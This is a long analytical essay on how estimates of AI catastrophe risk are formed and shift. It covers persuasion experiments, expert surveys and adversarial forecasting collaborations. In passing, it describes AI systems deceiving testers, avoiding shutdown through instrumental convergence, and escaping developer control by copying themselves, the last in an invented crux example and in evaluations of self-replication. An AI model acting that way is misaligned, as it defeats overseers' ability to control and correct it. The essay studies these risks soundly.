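People who notice that experts are worried but never hear a number can overestimate the probability the experts have in mind. In October 2005, before a meeting about bird flu, researchers surveyed public health experts and technology experts on the chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%. The technology experts gave higher figures, and *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests that they had most likely seen their colleagues' concern and inferred a high probability. But even a 10% chance gave the public health experts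 good reason to worry, since participants expected the disease to kill 15% of those who caught it. A person who settles on even odds because so many serious people seem frightened of AI may be making the same mistake.

Longer texts had a clearer effect in another experiment. Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, asked more than 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about the dangers of AI. The fifth, a placebo, discussed whether we live in a computer simulation. Average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and readers of all four AI essays ended up more concerned than readers of the placebo. There was no clear difference between the effects of the four AI essays.

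The essays stressed different steps of the argument, but readers of different essays did not seem to change their minds about different steps. Average agreement that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and agreement that a hostile one would defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. Alexander wonders whether readers became more worried in general and then raised all their answers, but his data were too noisy to tell. If so, they were not judging each premise separately and multiplying the probabilities.

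One commenter objected that readers could tell which essays were meant to worry them, and may have given higher figures out of politeness towards a writer they liked. Half the sample had given no answer beforehand, and their final answers were much the same as the others'. This only partly answers the objection, because readers with no earlier figure to raise could still have given a high one to be polite.

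### An evening at Harvard

The audience at Soares's Harvard talk heard much more than a paragraph or an essay. On March 11, 2026, he spoke for about 13 minutes and then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Kestin asked, for instance, whether systems trained on human writing might find it easier to understand what people want. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after.

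Kestin and Soares report that the median moved from the 40–60% range, or "roughly a coin flip", to the 60–80% range. The average rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each answer counted as the midpoint of its range. A median can move up a whole range when a few people move into the next one. 29 people raised their answer (33%), 6 lowered it (7%) and 54 gave the same answer twice (61%).

Most of the 89 people did not choose "roughly a coin flip" before the talk, even though the median answer fell in that range. The average and the share of answers at 40% or above imply that between 7 and 34 people chose it. The summary figures would look nearly the same if nobody had held any opinion and everyone had picked one of the seven ranges at random. The median would still fall in the middle range, the average would be 50% rather than the actual 50.5%, and 57% of answers would be at 40% or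 above, as they were in the real audience. People were probably not choosing at random, since random choosers would give the same answer twice only 14% of the time. But a person can also remember an arbitrary answer for an hour and repeat it.

People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| How much they had heard before | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
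| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had given similar probabilities before the event. Newcomers would be expected to move more, because more of the arguments were new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, but the fall among experts comes from just two people, too few to support much of an explanation. The survey also asked about familiarity only afterwards, when an hour of discussion might have changed people's sense of how much they had known.

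Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the 89 would have changed their answers after an evening about something else. The AI Impacts polls give a rough idea. In those polls, 35% of people changed their number after one short argument, close to the 39% at Harvard. But only 57% of those who changed their number in the main AI Impacts poll raised it, compared with 83% at Harvard, and noise can't easily explain the difference.

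Something other than the quality of the arguments might explain the increase, though. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin, his co-author on the study, chaired the conversation. Soares could also answer each objection as it came up, whereas the replies in the AI Impacts poll went unanswered. The Harvard talk was therefore a rough test of the commenter's proposal to answer every counterargument, and the audience's estimates rose.

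The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest gains among people who had previously heard only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely revised their beliefs. It may be, but newcomers would probably grow more confident after an hour with a skilled advocate whether or not he was right. The averaging rule allows a rise of 6 points if the case was better than the audience had expected, but one evening isn't enough to show whether it was, or whether such talks always raise the numbers.

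### What people do with mixed evidence

The audiences so far mostly heard one side, or one side with objections, whereas people who settle at 50% have usually heard two conflicting cases. The best-known experiment on how people respond to conflicting cases is the death-penalty study that inspired the example of Alice and Bob. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports that, among 48 students, those on each side found the study that supported their view more convincing and better conducted. Psychologists call this tendency to accept welcome evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest biased assimilation.

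Those students had opinions to defend, so someone at even odds is not much like them. In four later studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues, and people's reports of how their attitudes had changed showed polarisation on capital punishment. This polarisation was generally stronger among people whose attitudes were already extreme. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* separates two changes that earlier work had counted together. Some people move from a moderate position to a more extreme one, which does not happen often after mixed evidence. Others start out neutral and form a moderate opinion, which the paper calls "articulating a position". A person with no view on AI who reads both sides and settles on 35% or 65% may only have articulated a position, which would not show that mixed evidence drives people apart.

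Biased assimilation can be reasonable. When a previously reliable researcher reports a result that contradicts everything else you know, it makes sense to suspect a mistake. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a person who only partly trusts a study. This person gives some weight to the study as described, and the rest to an imagined version that depends on their own prior. Under certain conditions, mixed evidence makes this person more confident in the view they already held. The danger is counting the prior twice, once as the starting point and again in deciding which evidence to believe.

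In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed a remedy in which people are made to think about possibilities at odds with their current belief, and tested it in two experiments. A reader who dismisses a report of an AI system deceiving its testers could ask whether they would have found the same faults in the method if the system had behaved well, and a worried reader who accepts the report could ask whether they would still have trusted the method.

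People can divide even over a subject they have hardly heard of. In the 2000s, few people knew about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) reports an experiment with 1,850 people, some of whom received balanced information about risks and benefits while others received none. With that information, people with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to be relaxed about technology in general, came to see mainly benefits, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values came to see mainly risks. This did not support the expectation of many commentators, who had inferred from polls that people would think nanotechnology safe once they learned more, because the few who already knew about it mostly did. An earlier paper by the same team, *Affect,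 Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2007), found that even a small amount of information could change people's views, in a direction that depended heavily on their values.

The polls had misled the commentators because people who already liked technology had read about this one. Their attitude explained both their knowledge and their confidence in its safety.

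For AI the correlation is reversed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and it gives their lack of knowledge as a likely cause. Alexander found the same pattern among his readers, but his explanation was that people who think AI is dangerous have a reason to study it. The nanotechnology experiment gives us reason to doubt that unconcerned researchers would become worried if they read more, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't. The newcomers at Harvard did raise their estimates, but they had chosen to come, so they may have resembled the people whose values inclined them to see risks.

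The participants in these studies could not check the nanotechnology claims themselves, just as most people cannot check claims about neural networks. They may have decided which half of the balanced information to believe from a general sense of whether new technology turns out well, which can be a reasonable prior.

### Whether the change lasts

The Harvard audience answered the second survey at the end of the evening, and the AI Impacts participants gave their second number minutes after the first. At that point people still remember the argument and may not have thought of a reply. A rise in their number shows that the argument had some effect on their answer, but they may return to the old number once they forget the argument or a friend raises an objection.

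Alexander is the only one of these researchers who later asked participants about AI again. After a month, about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained, which is a lot for a single essay, and readers of the AI essays were still more concerned than readers of the placebo. But about a third of the original participants did not return, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The readers also belonged to a community that often discussed AI, which would have reminded them of the arguments during the month. Studies in which people argue for many weeks test something different, because participants have time to find replies and hear them answered.

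Even a lasting change in a person's estimate may not change what they do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for getting people to act, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential. The researchers think existential risk did poorly because reminders of death make people defensive and a danger nobody has experienced is hard to relate to one's own life. Some of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public. The study measured willingness to act, not probabilities, so messages about existential risk may have raised people's estimates while doing little to make them act.

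Familiarity with the arguments may do more than forgetting to keep people's estimates from changing. Three-quarters of the Harvard attendees who had already heard a great deal about AI risk gave the same answer after an hour with one of the best-known people warning about it. Alexander's less informed readers moved only slightly more than the rest, by 0.8 points compared with 0.5, and the difference could have been chance. But only about 2% of his readers had never heard of the debate, so he had few newcomers to test. If the Harvard pattern is real, another short argument would probably do little to change the estimate of someone who has spent years reading both sides and stayed at 50%.

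## Surveys: what informed people answer, and how firmly

People who work on AI have had years to weigh the arguments about its dangers, and few of them answer 50%. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which has run four since 2016, all of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace and colleagues analysed the third, from October 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth, which participants answered in December 2024, though AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

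Other surveys have reached people with different expertise. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and prominent thinkers they had invited, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Its ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Grace and colleagues also cite, for comparison, a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments.

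| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | AI researchers | The long-run result is extremely bad, such as extinction, assuming machines outdo workers at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
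| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | up to 1,580 | 10% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 88 | 0.38% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | General experts on existential risk | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 15 | 4.75% | – |
| Summit, February 2026 | AI-safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% |
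| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | – | 2% | – |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | The same, if progress to 2030 is rapid | – | 10% | – |

Most of these rows can't be compared. The summit's organisers asked about catastrophe from any cause, and one respondent mainly had in mind dangers such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The tournament counted only extinction, which leaves out futures where people survive but have permanently lost control. LEAP counted deaths and attached a condition about AI progress. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another 10%, from more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, but that figure was for a far smaller disaster than any in the table, one with more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further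 safeguards.

A difference in the question may explain why researchers' typical estimate seems to double in a little over a year between the first and third rows, which are the most closely matched. In 2023 the median was already 10% among participants who answered a question about human inability to control AI. The 10% for December 2024 is Hanania's figure for a survey of that month, very probably this one, and he describes the outcome only as "extinction or extreme disempowerment".

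People who quote these results often also change the outcome being estimated. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median was something like a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". But a researcher who expected people to survive and lose control over their future could have contributed to that 10%.

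The first two rows show an effect of format, because participants who answered the first question also received the second. The second question assumed that very capable machines exist, which should have raised the answers, but the mean fell from 16.2% to 9%. One likely reason is that people had to divide 100% among five outcomes on the second question, from extremely good to extremely bad. A participant who might have written 50% to mean "no idea" would have had only 50% left for the other four. Some may also have counted disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad. The median was 5% both times, so the difference comes mostly from the high answers.

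### How rare even odds is

On the first question, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%, because a minority of participants gave much higher answers than the rest. The half who answered 5% or less contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

The main results don't give the share of participants who answered exactly 50%, but they do put an upper limit on it. On that question, 47% answered 10% or more, and the mean was 16.2%. Even if everyone below 50% had given the lowest answer consistent with the other figures, only about 28% could have answered 50% or higher. The true share is probably much smaller, because this calculation assumes that nobody answered 20% or 30%. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* quotes the researchers as saying that one participant in ten gave at least a 25% chance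 to outcomes in the range of extinction. If that refers to the question everyone received, at most one in ten answered 50% or higher.

Reports of the survey more often mention the share who gave at least 10%. It was 38% on the question with five outcomes, and between 41% and 51% on the three questions about extinction and disempowerment. VentureBeat and one passage of the paper use "greater than 10%" instead of "at least 10%". The difference matters because many people answered exactly 10%. "Greater than" can't be right for the 51%, because the median on that question would then have been above 10%, and it wasn't.

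Even odds was much more common among the leaders at the 2026 summit. A quarter of them answered 50% or higher. Nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, and at least six were between 50% and 69%. But even odds was a minority view there too, and the most common answers were from 20% to 29%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023.

The median answer in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience was "roughly a coin flip", which looks unusual beside either group. Kestin and Soares compare it with the 5% median from 2023 and attribute the gap to who chose to attend, differences in the wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

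Some of the people at 50% may only have meant that they had no idea. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI before 2050. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. If the newspaper had insisted on a number, some of that third group might have answered 50%.

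Researchers do seem comfortable giving even odds on earlier steps of the argument for danger. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems did nearly all research. The median answer was "even chance (41–60%)". Participants also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median was at least an even chance for every trait except taking actions to gain power, which the best-known arguments for extinction depend on. A researcher can therefore be undecided about whether AI will transform the world quickly and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

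### Criticisms and replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes headlines saying researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines left out that the figure also covered disempowerment. They also made the median sound like a shared belief, though nearly half the group gave at least 10%.

Another worry is that each participant saw only one of the three extinction questions. In 2022, only 149 people answered the version without a deadline. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey answered questions about outcomes like extinction in two ways, and that the medians were similar across four questions. It adds that a 5% risk within 100 years implies a risk of at least 5% over all time, so the version with a deadline supports the one without. This answers the complaint about small samples well, but it does less to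 show that the high answers are meaningful, since those changed a lot between formats.

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from the same survey's questions about timing. When AI Impacts asked when machines would outdo people at every task, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When it asked about every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116, though an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. Some participants named the year by which a given probability would be reached, while others gave a probability for a given year. The two methods should produce the same forecast, but for the question about every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second.

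Grace and colleagues say they don't know why questions about tasks and occupations gave such different results. Participants may have thought of the two as less closely connected than they are, and the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. The team assigned wordings at random to detect such effects. This is a good reason to trust the comparisons between wordings, but it doesn't show which wording best captured what people believed.

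Survey results also depend on who chooses to respond. Two other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite had answers from 524 of 2,652 machine-learning researchers and from 327 of 6,323 language researchers. Suppose researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance are twice as likely as others to fill in a survey about AI. If they make up 47% of respondents, they are only 31% of the whole group. Grace and colleagues checked their own surveys for this kind of bias and found that most groups took part at similar rates. They also found that seniority made little difference to the answers. But people who never responded may have had different opinions from colleagues of the same age and rank who did.

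Critics of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular outlook, then circulated memos by some of its most prominent proponents. One organiser agreed that an event about existential risk attracts people who worry about it. But he doubted that the memos had much influence, because many attendees had thought about the questions beforehand and had probably answered before reading the memos. Even if the answers were the attendees' own, they can't show how worried informed people are in general, because the group was chosen largely for its concern.

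Researchers who build AI are not experts in forecasting or in how governments behave. Grace and colleagues concede this, and present the survey answers as one piece of evidence rather than a reliable guide to the truth.

### Estimates with a condition attached

A single probability of catastrophe combines a forecast of how fast AI will improve with a judgement of how dangerous it would then be. In LEAP's Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute separated the two by describing different states of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Participants estimated the risk for each scenario without having to say which they expected.

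| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2% and 10% figures each assume one scenario. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would arrive at an overall estimate of 6%. Someone certain of rapid progress would arrive at 10%. To reach even odds, that person would also have to think very capable AI is much more dangerous than the median expert does, or include in their estimate a permanent loss of control that kills few people.

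Half of the risk in the rapid scenario comes after 2050, at least two decades after AI has caught up with the best humans. Christiano's 2023 estimates covered the first ten years after people build powerful AI. So two people can agree about how soon such systems will arrive but disagree about how long the dangerous period will last.

Speed explains only part of the gap between the scenarios. News of rapid progress would also be evidence, for instance, that governments had not stopped it. The institute claims only to have partly identified the added risk. It also asked about catastrophes from any cause, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario but only about 30% in the slow one. This is another reason not to read the summit's 25%, which covered all causes, as a p(doom).

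In an earlier LEAP survey, experts predicted that 23% of LEAP's panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. This doesn't supply the missing probability for that scenario, because a person certain that 23% of a divided panel will choose it gives the same answer as a person who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The institute first reported the figure as a plain probability, then corrected its wording after criticism, partly from a blogger called titotal, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The experts may also have expected too little of AI, since Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that they had underestimated progress on technical tests.

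### The reasons behind the numbers

LEAP's participants explained their forecasts in writing. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into protecting people.

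That is a disagreement about causes rather than values. Truong and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025 from podcast debates about AI risk, where speakers differed over what would lead to what rather than over moral premises. If this is true more widely, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute. But podcast guests are a narrow group, and a person who argues about causes in public may still be most influenced by a sense of which mistake would be worse.

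Some experts may also give low estimates because they lack knowledge. In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field also found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. The sample was small, and some experts may have known the idea of instrumental convergence but not the term.

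AI Impacts' 2023 survey results make it harder to explain low estimates by ignorance alone. Some participants read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of these, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they generally did not consider it more valuable to work on at present. In another part of the survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers apparently take the problem seriously but still think the public is worried for the wrong reasons.

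Many participants also saw a chance of both very good and very bad outcomes. Of those who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result. Of those who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Giving catastrophe a low probability is therefore often compatible with supporting precautions, and 70% of participants wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

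### How far the answers move

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely an extremely bad outcome was, and the median answer was 5% each time. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers moved their forecast for machines that outdo people at every task from 2060 to 2047. But their average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These changes are compatible because AI Impacts told people to assume the machines would exist when answering the question about outcomes, so an earlier arrival date matters only if less time to prepare makes a bad outcome more likely.

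However, different people took part each time, and the 2023 survey drew on six journals and conferences instead of two. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new sources, so the wider sample probably explains little of the fall. But the median can stay constant even when many people change their minds, if as many become more worried as less worried.

LEAP can detect such movement because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Participants estimated twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, and 74% stayed within one point of their first answer on the question's scale. The other 26% moved further, though some of them may have answered carelessly one of the two times. The question measured the size of AI's effects but not how good or bad they would be, so a participant could have gone from expecting a cure for most diseases to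 expecting a catastrophe without changing the answer.

The panel could have stayed put without ignoring the news. According to the survey begun in April 2026 for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By the averaging rule, progress that the panel already expected gives it no reason to change its mind much.

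All of these surveys predate the autumn of 2026. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that safety researchers' warnings had become much more urgent within weeks, and that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds. Kokotajlo, for example, now expected AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. The article quotes some of the most alarmed people in the field, so it can't show whether typical researchers changed their views too. A person may also expect a crisis sooner without thinking it more likely to end badly.

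According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first days of October on whether AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% called this very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI's long-run effect to be good, and only 10% expected it to be extremely bad. These answers are too vague to show whether researchers had moved any closer to even odds.

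## Structured debates: sceptics and worried experts try to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who, unlike survey respondents, had to defend their forecasts to others who disagreed. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI and other threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation with incentives for accurate predictions. Participants also had an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

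*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI.

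Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had spent so much time among people impressed by AI that he was unprepared to explain himself to intelligent people who thought it was mostly hype.

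The institute then organised a smaller debate about AI alone in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call it an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants took part. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group.

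The two groups argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. On the call, both had to summarise the other's view and then look for evidence that might change their minds. Sceptics received extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

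Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, under a narrow definition. The catastrophe had to drive humanity extinct or, for at least a million years, keep its population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems made all the decisions and a billion people lived comfortably under them would not count, though many worried people would call it doom.

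| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Worried group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Worried group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved towards the worried experts. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. At the end, the median sceptic would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the worried group's median.

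The debate itself accounts for little of even this small change. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had decided that an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of the project's definition of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

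Even odds would have been an extreme answer in either group. At least half of the worried participants finished at 20% or lower, and the highest final estimate was 55%.

Opponents in other adversarial collaborations seem to change their minds more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% found it complicated. Some of these scholars said that the study they ran together had shown when each side's theory holds, but nobody can run a study of whether humanity survives until 2100.

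### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The simplest was that the participants hadn't understood each other, or hadn't tried hard enough. To check this, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side.

The answers mostly matched. Both groups wrote that sceptics think extinction requires many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Both wrote that worried experts think AI is improving fast, nobody knows how to align it, and companies have reasons to hurry. Both also mentioned instrumental convergence (systems with different goals seeking the same resources).

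But the sceptics left out Soares's argument against Carlsmith's multi-step estimate, that survival also requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought this omission important. It could be, because someone who has missed the argument may think that a longer story always makes the danger less likely. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one worried participant making the argument, in a three-word sentence, so it may not have featured much in the debate.

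Sceptics were also much more likely than worried participants to list caution among the best arguments for concern, meaning that society should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. A person can accept this argument without raising their probability of that outcome. One sceptic called a 1% risk high, and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. This is true of precautions that require little sacrifice, but some more demanding ones would be justified only at the higher risk.

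People can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. But seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven worried participants were satisfied with the other group, while three worried participants were dissatisfied. Lack of effort is an even less likely explanation for the sceptics, who worked the equivalent of two full weeks.

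The project tested the sceptics' resistance to persuasion more thoroughly than the worried group's. Sceptics did the extra reading, questioned the specialists and spent more than twice as long on the project. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that more exposure to the case for danger would not persuade forecasters like these, but weaker evidence that more exposure to the sceptical case would not persuade safety researchers.

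### How to measure what would change a mind

The groups might instead have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If they agreed about what a particular event would mean and disagreed only about whether it would happen, they could wait and see. The project therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's credence in the disputed claim. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about events before 2030.

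Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers then used the averaging rule to work out how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

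A crux is valuable to a person if they don't know the answer and if learning it would change their credence a lot. The project's measure compares their uncertainty before and after they learn the answer. It uses entropy, which for a credence p is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at 50% and falls to 0 at 0% or 100%. It resembles the p(1 − p) that Augenblick and Rabin use, but is more sensitive to changes in very small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

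Let c be the probability that the event happens, p₁ the person's credence in catastrophe if it does, and p₀ their credence if it doesn't. The value of the crux is then:

H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

The most valuable question would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Its value is H(p), because it would remove all the uncertainty. Dividing a crux's value by H(p) gives that value as a fraction of the maximum.

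Here is an example with invented numbers. Anna is worried about AI and Ben is sceptical. They are considering whether an AI system will escape its developers' control by 2030 and copy itself to other computers.

| Invented example | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 30% | 1% |
| Probability of the escape | 40% | 10% |
| Credence if it happens | 45% | 5.5% |
| Credence if it doesn't | 20% | 0.5% |
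| Value, as a share of the maximum | 6% | 11% |

Anna's uncertainty is now 0.88. It would rise to 0.99 if the escape happened, because she would be closer to 50%, and fall to 0.72 if it didn't. The average is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.83, so learning the answer would remove 0.05 on average, or about 6% of her uncertainty. Ben would move by fewer percentage points, but the answer would remove a larger share of his uncertainty because he has so little.

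A second measure shows whether a crux would bring two people together. Anna and Ben are 29 points apart. They would be 39.5 points apart if the escape happened and 19.5 if it didn't. Averaging the log-odds of their probabilities for the escape gives a joint probability of 21%, so the expected gap is 0.21 × 39.5 + 0.79 × 19.5, or about 24 points. The answer should therefore bring them about five points closer on average, although an escape would push them further apart. (The project measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, so its percentages do not follow exactly from subtracting one credence from another.)

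### The cruxes they found

The project's best crux for narrowing disagreement resembles the invented one. It is whether METR, or a similar group, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. But for a typical pair, with the sceptic at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point.

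Most of this narrowing would come from evaluators not reaching such a conclusion by the deadline. The median worried participant gave a 25% chance that they would reach it, and the median sceptic gave 1%. If they don't, the median worried participant would lower their estimate of AI risk from 25% to about 23%. If evaluators do find these abilities, the median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that would hardly reduce the gap in percentage points. A positive result would even reassure some worried participants, because it would mean that evaluators could detect dangerous abilities in time to act.

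The two groups had very different cruxes. The table gives the median probability of each event by 2030, followed by the median probability of catastrophe if it happens. Before considering any event, the median probability of catastrophe was 25% among the worried experts and 0.1% among the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20%, then 6% | 3%, then 0.1% |
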